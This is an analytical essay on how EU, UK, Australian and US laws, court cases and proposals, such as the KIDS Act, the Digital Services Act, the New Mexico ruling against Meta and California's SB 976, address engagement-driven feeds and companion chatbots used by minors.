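Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for their privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published more than 60 pages of guidelines to make this duty more concrete (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The recommended measures include private accounts by default and turning off features that can lead to excessive use. The guidelines are advice, so a company may try to satisfy Article 28 in another way.

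For feeds, the guidelines focus on the signals platforms use to recommend content. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), which published *Better Feeds*, calls the guidelines the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit signals, such as scrolling, from explicit ones, such as survey answers. The guidelines say that platforms should prioritise explicit signals and that a minor's feedback should have a "lasting impact" on the feed. This addresses the British teenagers' complaint that "not interested" buttons had little effect. *Recommender systems and search features*, an EU guide for families from Better Internet for Kids, adds that platforms should recommend only age-appropriate content and limit the data they collect for recommendations.

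A platform could follow all this advice and keep optimising for engagement. If a girl says she likes dancing, the platform could show her only dance videos and still pick the ones it expects her to watch longest. KGI therefore argued that the guidelines should also require platforms to optimise for long-term value to the user instead of engagement.

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and the reasons for their relative importance, but not to publish the numerical weights. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, but users have to select it, and few people change settings of this kind.

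### The cases against TikTok and Meta

Very large platforms must also assess the risks their services create and take effective steps to reduce them. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) notes that the term "addictive design" doesn't appear in the DSA. To act against it, the Commission has to argue that a design creates a risk the company failed to assess or reduce.

The Commission made this argument against TikTok on 6 February 2026, in a preliminary finding that covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026), it said "rewarding" users with new content can increase the urge to keep scrolling and may weaken self-control. It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at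 night and how often users opened it. TikTok rejected the findings.

Meta's internal research showed that a company can detect night-time use. In a test that rewards time spent, an extra hour after midnight counts as a success, but if the Commission's reasoning holds, a very large platform would have to treat it as a possible sign of harm.

The Commission opened an investigation into Meta in 2024 because it believed the designs of Facebook and Instagram might stimulate behavioural addictions in minors. In April 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough to assess and reduce the risk of under-13s using the two services. That finding is about access, so Meta could address it with better age checks without changing how it ranks posts.

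In November 2026 the Commission made a further preliminary finding against TikTok. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, reports that the finding concerned the risk of users falling into rabbit holes, particularly the repeated exposure of young users and vulnerable adults to content that can harm their mental health. TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements and that it gives users direct control over what they see.

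This case concerns the system's objective more directly than the earlier ones, because the alleged harm comes from the ranking itself. But TikTok could respond by capping repetition, for example by allowing no more than three sad videos in every 35. That might ease the Commission's concern, yet TikTok could still use predicted viewing time to choose the other 32.

In a preliminary finding, the Commission sets out its case against a company, which can then inspect the evidence, reply and offer changes. Only after that can the Commission make a final decision that the company broke the law and fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Dittmer, who writes from Amnesty International's side of the debate, considers this process too slow. It starts from the platforms' own risk reports and leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear enough standards.

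### What the KIDS Act would require of feeds

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026 (*Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that the act reverses the burden of proof and that "it is for platforms to show they are safe by design". Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

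Article 9 covers social media and video-sharing platforms. They must not have a design that is "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors". Galissaire lists the main examples:

- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks;
- notifications that pull minors back to the service;
- rewards for posting or livestreaming;
- mechanisms that press users to return regularly or lose a benefit, as streaks do.

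The words "or likely" mean that a regulator would not have to prove that a company wanted children to overuse its service. But a service could remove every feature on this list and still rank videos by predicted watch time.

Article 10 deals with ranking. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, sets out four duties for recommender systems that serve minors:

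- They must give "priority and primary weight" to preferences that users state.
- By default, they must not make recommendations driven by implicit signals from a minor's behaviour.
- They must not rely on personal data from outside the service.
- They must not expose minors to suggested content that endangers their privacy, safety or security, even if the danger comes only from repetition.

Article 10 also requires companies to design "optimisation" for minors so that it doesn't exploit their vulnerability or attention, and to build in measures of quality, safety and mental health outcomes. It therefore covers both places where a company sets its objective: the ranking formula and the measures it uses to judge changes. But a company could record how well its young users sleep and still keep whichever changes raise watch time, unless regulators treat that as exploiting attention.

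### The two videos under Article 10

In the earlier example, the feed scored a science clip for a 14-year-old boy at 0.60 and a body comparison video at 1.36. The effect of Article 10 would depend on which parts of the formula count as implicit signals.

| What the company removes | Science clip | Body comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 1.36 |
| Watch time | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Watch time and comments | 0.10 | 0.06 |
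| Watch time, comments and likes | 0 | 0 |

Watch time is clearly an implicit signal, but removing it alone doesn't change which video ranks first. A comment is harder to classify, because the boy writes it on purpose but may not mean it as a request for more videos like that one. KGI groups likes with clicks as engagement. If regulators agreed, the formula would have no signals left, and the company would have to ask the boy what he wanted or rank videos by something other than his behaviour.

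The phrase "primary weight" could also cause trouble, because a company could give explicit signals by far the largest weights while behaviour still decided most of the ranking. In X's published formula, the largest weight, −234, belongs to reporting a post, which is an explicit signal. If a viewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, that weight lowers the post's score by only 0.02. Forty-five seconds of viewing, at 0.004 a second, raises it by 0.18. Regulators would need to look at how much each signal changes the order of real feeds.

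The drawback of a strict reading of Article 10's ban on implicit signals is that it could turn off by default both the watch-time formula and recommendations ranked by whether the boy would call a video worth his time. Companies have to predict his answer to rank videos that way, and existing systems do so largely from behaviour. Quality ratings and topics chosen by the boy would remain, but companies have published less evidence about how well a feed works with those alone.

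### What the KIDS Act would require of chatbots

The KIDS Act also covers AI companions and general chatbots. Wery (2026), in *KIDS Act*, reports that the proposal defines an AI companion as a system whose lasting, personalised interaction simulates or facilitates a social, emotional or interpersonal relationship. It defines a general conversational chatbot as one that can help with many subjects, which excludes tools limited to a specialised function, such as customer service or an educational application.

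*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes three main duties that Article 14 would impose on companies. They would have to avoid designs that simulate personal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. They would also have to prevent chatbots, by default, from using information from earlier conversations in later ones, and evaluate the risks of a system before putting it on the market. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

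These duties cover how a chatbot behaves and what it remembers, and let the company decide how to train it. A developer could still reward answers that get a thumbs-up. But many adolescents seem to prefer a chatbot that talks like a friend, so a developer who trained on young users' approval would have to counteract that training to comply.

Turning off memory by default should make it harder for a chatbot to act like a companion, but memory can also protect a child. If a girl mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks on Tuesday how many painkillers are in a packet, a chatbot that has no record of Monday's conversation may treat the question as harmless.

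The proposal would let parents enable and control under-13s' access to chatbots, rather than ban it. Galissaire questions this reliance on parents, using a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Forty per cent of the 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general AI tools at least weekly, but parents put the figure at 26 per cent. Sixteen per cent of that age group regularly used AI companions. Only 32 per cent of parents felt well enough supported to guide their children, and 42 per cent said they got no support.

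In the same survey, 59 per cent of teenagers who used AI companions said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45 per cent for general AI tools. Galissaire warns against reading this as addiction. Still, the difference gives some reason to regulate companions at least as strictly as general chatbots. Galissaire also asks why a 12-year-old could use a companion with a parent's permission but could not have a social media account.

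### Age limits in the KIDS Act

The proposal would set these steps for social media and video-sharing services with certain risky features:

| Age | Access |
|---|---|
| Under 3 | None |
| 3 to 12 | No account; children's video services through a guardian's account, for up to an hour a day and without recommendations |
| 13 and 14 | A "mini account" that a guardian sets up and supervises, for up to an hour a day |
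| 15 to 17 | Their own account, with the rules on feeds and features still in place |

Schaefer (2026) reports in *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* that in July an expert panel had recommended EU-wide restrictions for under-13s. The Commission added the later step at 15. One reason it gives for a common age is that diverging national rules made it harder to run a single digital market.

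The age limit is also a rule about design, because it applies only to services with at least one of five features. According to Rijo, these are livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, recommendations based on profiling, recommendations from outside a user's existing connections, and features that prolong use or prompt people to return. A service that showed friends' posts in date order and had none of the five features could still accept 13-year-olds.

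This gives companies a reason to build simpler services, but little reason to improve a personalised feed for younger teenagers. A platform that profiled 14-year-olds to find the videos they would later value most would face the same age limit as one that profiled them to maximise watch time. The limit would still apply if a platform removed four of the five features.

The rules on feeds and features would apply to every user unless the company had established that the user was over 18. This would give companies a reason to check ages, which American privacy law discourages.

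Existing users would have to go through such checks too. Within six months of the date the rules start to apply, platforms would have to disable the accounts of under-15s and of anyone whose age they cannot establish. If, for example, 2 per cent of adults failed a check because they lacked the right document or refused to show it, a platform with a million adult users would have to disable 20,000 of their accounts.

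None of this is law yet. As Smalley (2026) explains in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, both the European Parliament and the member states must support the proposal, and they may change it. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* invites public comments.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace an older EU law on unfair commercial practices and protect adults as well as children. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Act would prohibit online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or "materially distort" their economic behaviour. Unlike the DSA's similar rule, this one would apply to every business with an online interface.

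The EU's digital fairness proposal would let people turn off addictive features, whereas the KIDS Act would keep such features away from minors in the first place, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. The evidence on default settings supports her argument, as even a teenager who wants to stop scrolling may not look for the setting.

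Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. This could bring the law closer to what a feed is built to optimise, since an app could break it by manipulating a boy into watching for another hour, even if he never buys anything. A regulator would still have to decide whether the app manipulated him or he simply enjoyed the video.

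For minors, the proposal would prohibit advertising based on profiling, ban loot boxes (paid items with random contents) and require paid virtual currencies to be turned off unless a parent approves them. It would also restrict personalised prices likely to cause harm. The rules on advertising and prices would apply when a business knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, and it wouldn't have to collect more data to find out. That threshold protects privacy, but it also gives companies an incentive not to find out who is a minor, which the KIDS Act is designed to avoid.

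Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on this proposal either. If they adopt it, businesses would have 12 months to comply, and the Commission could fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect much of the EU.

### The AI Act and school systems

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age "with the objective, or the effect", of materially distorting their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can therefore break the rule without meaning to. Significant harm is a demanding test, however. A chatbot that persuades a dependent 13-year-old to cut off her friends might meet it, but a feed that makes her lose half an hour of sleep probably wouldn't.

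The Act also classes some educational systems as high-risk, including those that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes or watch for cheating in tests. Once the duties for these systems apply, developers will have to consider whether a system is likely to harm under-18s. They will also have to state in the technical documentation "what the system is designed to optimise for" and how much the different parameters matter. This is the most direct requirement to state an objective among the rules discussed in this section.

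This record is for the authorities, not for parents or pupils, and the Act has no list of acceptable objectives. If an EU country used a grading model like England's in 2020, the developers could meet the documentation duty by accurately recording that it predicted each school's spread of grades. The model could still lower a strong pupil's grade from an A because they attended a weak school.

Homework chatbots may escape the main rules. A tutor that evaluates what a pupil has learned in order to choose her next exercise would count as high-risk, but a specialised chatbot that only helps her finish an exercise probably would not, even though a chatbot of this kind lowered exam scores in the Turkish experiment. The KIDS Act's definition of a general chatbot also leaves out educational applications.

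### Britain's two sets of codes

Britain approaches the subject through both data protection and online safety. The Age Appropriate Design Code, from the Information Commissioner's Office, has applied since 2021 to online services that children are likely to use. It makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in design, and two of its 15 standards bear closely on objectives:

- Companies should not use children's data in ways that are obviously detrimental to their health or wellbeing, or that evidence has shown to be.
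- They should turn profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason to do otherwise, taking the child's best interests into account. If they do profile children, they need safeguards against harmful effects, such as feeding them content that is bad for their health.

The standard on detrimental use could in principle rule out an objective, because a company can't rank a child's feed by watch time without using data about the child. But few studies separate the effect of engagement ranking from the effect of social media in general, so a company can argue that nobody has shown its use of the data to be detrimental. The standard on profiling avoids this problem by making the company justify the profiling. A video app may still reply that its feed can't work without profiling, and the outcome then depends on how strictly the regulator interprets "compelling".

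Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. Its codes on protecting children, which took effect in July 2025, include three measures for recommender systems. Services that pose a relevant risk should keep pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. They should give less prominence to other harmful material, such as violent content. Larger services should also let children say they don't want to see something, and use that feedback.

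These measures work like the adjustments platforms already make after scoring posts. They should stop some of the worst recommendations that the avatar audits found. But a video that merely compares people's bodies might pass the filter, and the formula would still rank it above the science clip.

### Australia's limit at 16

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. Parents can't consent to an exception. Other countries have followed or plan to. LaCasse notes in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that Britain has announced a ban for under-16s.

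The eSafety Commissioner reported in January 2026 that platforms had restricted access to about 4.7 million accounts. That is action on a large scale, but one child can have several accounts, and some children may have opened new ones with a false age. The figure also doesn't measure whether anyone slept better or felt less lonely. To find that out, researchers would need to follow the same children over time and compare them with similar children the law didn't affect, which is difficult when a whole country changes its rules on one day.

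Australia's binding age limit doesn't regulate what a feed maximises for a 16-year-old. It also doesn't stop a 13-year-old from watching videos on a service that doesn't require an account, where she may lose the protections the service gives to users it recognises as teenagers. The eSafety Commissioner's position paper of May 2026 discusses recommender systems but creates no legal duties.

### Age limits or better design?

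An age limit removes the ranking, the notifications and the late-night messages together, so its supporters don't have to show which part of social media does the harm. It also doesn't depend on a company's description of how its own formula works. It may work better than a child holding back alone, because the child's friends have to leave too.

Dittmer objects that bans "regulate children" instead of companies, a phrase from a campaign by 130 organisations and experts. She would require feeds based on stated preferences and an end to infinite scroll and autoplay for users of all ages. A child who turns 15 or 16 would then join a safer service. Design rules would also protect children who evade the age limit, and many may do so by giving a false age, as the children interviewed in Mexico did. But a design rule that protects only users the platform recognises as minors would not protect a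 child who gives a convincing false age.

The choice between an age limit and better ranking depends on how much of the harm the ranking causes, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose each year on an engagement-ranked service lowers a teenager's wellbeing by 0.25 points, and the ranking causes r points of that loss. An age limit of 15 would prevent the whole loss at ages 13 and 14, or 0.50 points. Better ranking would prevent r points in each of the five years from 13 to 17, or 5r in total. A law that did both would prevent 0.50 + 3r.

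| Yearly cost of the ranking (r) | Age limit of 15 | Better ranking until 18 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

If half of the younger teenagers evade the age limit, its benefit falls to 0.25 points. If the ranking does most of the harm, an age limit adds little to a good design rule. Nobody has measured r for minors, so lawmakers who are confident in either policy alone are going beyond the evidence. This uncertainty supports combining the two policies, as the KIDS Act does, provided that the age limit doesn't harm children much in other ways.

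Those drawbacks affect children's rights as well as their wellbeing. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children's freedom to seek and receive information, meet others, play and have a say in matters that affect them, as well as their health and privacy. Under the KIDS Act, a 14-year-old looking online for LGBTQ+ support she lacks at home would need a guardian to open a mini account, and the guardian could approve or refuse each contact. A design rule would interfere less with her search, although an unpersonalised feed might make the right group harder to find.

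A single age is also hard to reconcile with the best interests principle, which allows the weight of each consideration to vary from child to child. Governments set fixed ages for driving and buying alcohol because individual assessments would be impractical, and they could defend an age limit for social media in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can change a feed to make it safer for 13-year-olds but can't make them safe drivers by redesigning a car.

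Children can also help decide the rules they live under. EU Child Participation's *EU Kids Act* presents the proposal to children through the EU's participation platform. Consulting them only on the age limit would miss much of what they know. The teenagers in the Bristol study could describe how repetition turned a comforting feed into a burden, and that experience is directly relevant to how regulators should interpret Article 10.

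## Can US states and courts change what a feed maximises?

On 6 August 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health but refused to order any change to its ranking algorithms. A California law goes further and bans most personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. A federal judge has let the state enforce it while Meta, Google and TikTok appeal. Neither the ruling nor the law specifies what a feed should maximise instead of engagement.

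### Two trials in New Mexico

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the court split the case into two phases. In February and March 2026 a jury considered whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. Jurors had to count the under-18s who would not have used the platforms if Meta had properly informed them. They found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

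In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the public nuisance claim without a jury. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory and argued that a court can make a factory stop its emissions but can't close it or obstruct its production. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court adopted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as the product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

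Of the $567 million, $420 million is for treatment, $90 million is for screening and assessment, and the rest is for prevention, referrals and evaluation. The state had proposed a 15-year plan, but the judge allowed five years and reduced the sum to reflect Meta's share of the market. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) puts the total from both phases at $942 million. That total is separate from the $25 billion penalty the state won in October over Meta's handling of user data. In *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) expect Meta to challenge that penalty.

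### What the judge ordered

For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must:

- limit use to 90 hours a month across Instagram and Facebook;
- stop push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, except for messages from connected users and urgent alerts;
- hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them;
- never recommend a minor's account to an adult who isn't connected to it, or let such an adult message the minor;
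- prevent romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots;
- show new users a daily screen about safe use for their first 30 days, including how to reset a feed that has become a rabbit hole.

The cap works out at three hours a day, which is looser than the two-hour default in Meta's settlement with state attorneys general. It would still cut use by more than a third among the top 1 per cent of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook, who spend at least 290 minutes a day there, or 145 hours in a 30-day month. But because the cap is monthly, a teenager could scroll for six hours a day until the middle of the month.

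Meta said it would appeal, and it has no deadline for introducing the changes, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). The five-year period for the measures pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

### Why he left the algorithms alone

The judge found that autoplay, infinite scroll, like counts and notifications make Meta's product "highly rewarding psychologically and neurochemically", particularly for adolescents, and that recommendations can create harmful feedback loops. He ordered no change to autoplay, infinite scroll or the ranking of posts, although the state had asked him to make Meta remove such features (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*).

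His first reason was that the state's requests on algorithms were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". The evidence at trial gives this some support. Arvind Narayanan, the state's expert on algorithms, testified that Meta could optimise for educational goals, ask users more often what they value, reduce the role of implicit signals and measure value over the long run. These are sensible aims, but a judge couldn't use them to tell whether Meta had complied. If Meta halved the weight of watch time, for example, the judge would have no threshold for deciding whether it had reduced the role of implicit signals enough.

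However, the same order includes precise rules for other algorithms. Meta may not recommend minors' accounts to unconnected adults, no matter how high the predicted chance of a follow. It must also improve its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material by at least 5 per cent over the five years. The judge could therefore set a measurable target for software when he had a suitable number.

His second reason was legal. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of content that others provide. The judge decided that the state's requests would probably violate both, because they would directly alter how Meta displays content.

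Section 230 had not protected Meta from the nuisance claim itself, which the judge saw as being about the platforms' design rather than users' posts. These two conclusions can be consistent, because a court can make a company pay for the effects of a design without telling it how to arrange other people's posts. But the judge cited no case for his view of the algorithm requests, and *Anderson v. TikTok*, which he had relied on earlier, makes that view harder to defend. In that case, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok when its algorithm promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the challenge. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own "expressive activity".

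By that reasoning, a company that calls its ranking its own speech may gain the First Amendment's protection but lose Section 230's, and the reverse may happen if it says it merely passes on other people's speech. Other courts have treated recommending posts as part of publishing them, which could let a company claim both protections. The New Mexico judge didn't explain which view he took.

His third reason was that an order would restrict Meta but not its competitors. He cited figures showing that 73 per cent of American teenagers use YouTube daily, 57 per cent use TikTok and 50 per cent use Instagram. If Instagram became less absorbing, some of its users might switch to other apps. Meta had also complained of unfair treatment and threatened to withdraw from the state, as Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico* reports.

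This is a good argument for a law that covers every company, but a weaker one for granting no relief at all. The judge restricted notifications and like counts for Meta alone, although its competitors also use them. He did not estimate what a different ranking formula would cost Meta. Engagement rose when Meta added predicted survey answers to one of its feeds, so some changes to what a feed maximises may cost a company nothing.

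Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist, told Huamani and Schuettler that she was disappointed that the judge left these features alone, though she supported hiding like counts. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives, said it was unclear which features do the most harm and that their combination matters most. If she is right, the order may help by removing part of that combination, but nobody can say how much harm will remain if the ranking stays the same.

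### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury sided with a young woman who sued over Instagram and YouTube, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Meta to appeal $567M ruling in New Mexico child mental health case*. She said she became depressed after getting hooked on social media. But a damages award compensates one person for past harm and doesn't require a company to change how it ranks posts.

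Damages can still change a company's choices if enough users win them. Suppose one teenage user in 10,000 wins $1 million. The company's expected cost is $100 per teenage user, so it would save money if it could prevent the claims by adopting a safer feed for less than that. But adding warnings, settling cases or continuing to appeal might be cheaper.

Other plaintiffs have had mixed results. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed Meta's appeal and let state attorneys general take the company to trial, according to *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the court saw Section 230 as a possible defence to liability, not as immunity from being sued. But Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social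 Media Suits* reports that in November a California state appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against Meta and other companies. The nuisance argument that succeeded in New Mexico may therefore fail elsewhere.

Settlements can go further than court orders, because a company can agree to terms that a judge might not be able to impose. Meta's August agreement with state attorneys general lets teenagers choose a feed without personalised ranking, while the New Mexico order contains nothing similar.

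### California's law on personalised feeds

California passed SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, in 2024. It defines an "addictive feed" as one that recommends or prioritises several pieces of user-generated media based on information about the user or the user's device. A company must get a parent's verifiable consent before providing such a feed to someone it knows is a minor. From January 2027, companies must also follow state rules for assessing whether users are minors.

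Under the definition, a feed can still respond to a teenager's explicit request for a particular creator or video, and a company can still use signals that a user is a minor. Parents must be able to limit a child's time on an addictive feed, with a default of one hour a day.

SB 976 therefore restricts the data a feed can use but doesn't restrict what it maximises. A company couldn't use a 14-year-old's history to personalise his feed, whether to maximise his watch time or to predict which videos he would later call worthwhile. But the definition seems to allow a feed that shows everyone the most popular videos. If viewers watch the body comparison for longer than the science clip, a feed that ranks by average watch time will still put the body comparison first. Once a parent consents, the company can go back to its usual formula.

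NetChoice, a trade group that includes Meta and Google, challenged the law before it took effect. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left the feed rules in place. Its opinion, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), required each company to show how its own feed works. The court did block one provision, which would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because that provision singled out speech by its content. EPIC, a privacy group that supported California, describes the decision in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025). The New Mexico judge took nearly the opposite view, considering like counts safe to regulate and feeds legally risky.

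Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, beginning with Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) and similar filings that November.

### Is choosing engagement a form of speech?

The day before the New Mexico ruling, a federal judge in California rejected the companies' free speech argument. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) addressed whether a personalised feed expresses anything. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that platforms express themselves when they remove or demote posts under their own content standards. It did not decide whether feeds that "respond solely to how users act online" are also expressive.

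The companies said that their feeds convey a message, roughly that the user will find this content interesting. They also pointed out that people design the systems and choose their objectives, including maximising engagement. Davila replied that setting an engagement objective had not been shown to be expressive. In Davila's view, a company makes a moral judgement about content when it bans hate speech, but not when its algorithm shows a boy cat videos. Davila called the feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

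The mirror comparison understates how much the company decides. Two companies with identical predictions about a child could weight them differently, so that one shows a prank video first and the other a shark film. Davila's conclusion could still hold, because a company can choose its weights for commercial reasons without expressing an opinion about sharks. But the companies have a better argument than the comparison suggests, especially if they can show that they chose their weights to favour a certain kind of content.

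His reasoning could also have the odd effect of making a feed that ranks only by predicted behaviour easier for a state to regulate than one that ranks by the company's own view of what is good for teenagers, because the second looks more like an editor's work. This may not matter much under SB 976, which doesn't restrict content standards, but it would if a state told companies by law which videos count as good for children.

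The companies also argued that the law stops young people from receiving information. Davila answered that minors can still search for anything on the platforms. But YouTube hosts 20 billion videos, and a teenager can't search for a hobby or a support group she has never heard of. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mackey (2026) similarly argues that the law violates teenagers' own rights by keeping recommended posts from them. This objection doesn't depend on whether Meta's algorithm expresses anything, so it could succeed even if Davila is right about the companies' speech.

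Meta says the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Davila's ruling was preliminary, and he noted that further facts could show the provisions to be unconstitutional. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that later in August he also refused to block the law during the appeal, because the companies hadn't shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm. In an October filing at the Ninth Circuit, the state argued that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

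### New York's feed law and California's chatbot law

New York passed its SAFE for Kids Act in 2024. The act defines an addictive feed much as California does, and it also requires a parent's consent before a company shows one to a minor. Companies also need consent to send minors notifications about these feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. The law takes effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules, and her office published draft rules in September 2025.

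The arguments for and against New York's law are much the same as those over California's SB 976. New York and other states filed a brief supporting the California law, pointing out that platforms could still recommend media in response to what a user deliberately does. A Ninth Circuit decision wouldn't bind courts in New York, but judges there would still have to decide whether a feed is speech.

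California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue, which adds to the legal pressure from the states' lawsuits against chatbot companies.

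An early version of the bill came closer to regulating the chatbot's objective. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from encouraging more engagement or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed, so a developer can still train a companion on young users' approval as long as it follows the rules on disclosure, breaks and content.

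### A request that a court could enforce

To satisfy the New Mexico judge's first objection, a state would have to specify a number, a group of users and a way to check the result. It could start from Meta's internal estimate that 7.4 per cent of teenagers on Instagram used it late at night. The table gives three invented requests for users under 18.

| Request | How the state could check it | Effect on what the feed maximises |
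|---|---|---|
| Give predicted watch time a weight of zero | Inspect the ranking formula | Removes one engagement signal, but comments and likes can still count |
| Reject any ranking change that raises late-night use by more than a set amount | Inspect the results of A/B tests | Keeps engagement as a goal but limits how Meta can pursue it |
| Cut late-night use from 7.4 to 5 per cent within two years | Measure it every six months | May have none, if Meta simply closes the app at night |

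All three are specific enough to enforce. The second would be practical even within New Mexico. If Meta split the state's 195,453 teenage Instagram users into two equal groups, and 7.4 per cent of one group used the app late at night, the test could reliably detect a rise to about 7.7 per cent in the other.

The legal objection is strongest against the first request, which would directly change the posts teenagers see. That request would probably fail before the New Mexico judge unless higher courts adopt Davila's view of engagement ranking and find that Section 230 doesn't apply, a question he didn't decide. The third request has the best chance. It resembles a pollution limit, since Meta could choose how to meet it and the state wouldn't have to object to any particular post. The New Mexico judgment cites a 1974 case in which the state's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a city to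 improve the quality of its treated sewage.

The second request falls between them. It does not concern the subject of any post, but Meta could argue that a veto over ranking changes is a veto over how it presents content.

None of the three removes the objection about burdening one company. The state could reduce the burden by limiting the order to minors and letting Meta choose the cheapest way to comply, but it couldn't stop a teenager from closing Instagram at midnight and opening TikTok. Meta would then meet its target without the teenager getting any more sleep. A state law could apply the same limit to every platform, but it would face the same free speech and Section 230 challenges. The New Mexico Department of Justice now plans to seek new legislation, but its published recommendations concentrate on age verification and consumer protection and don't mention how feeds rank posts.
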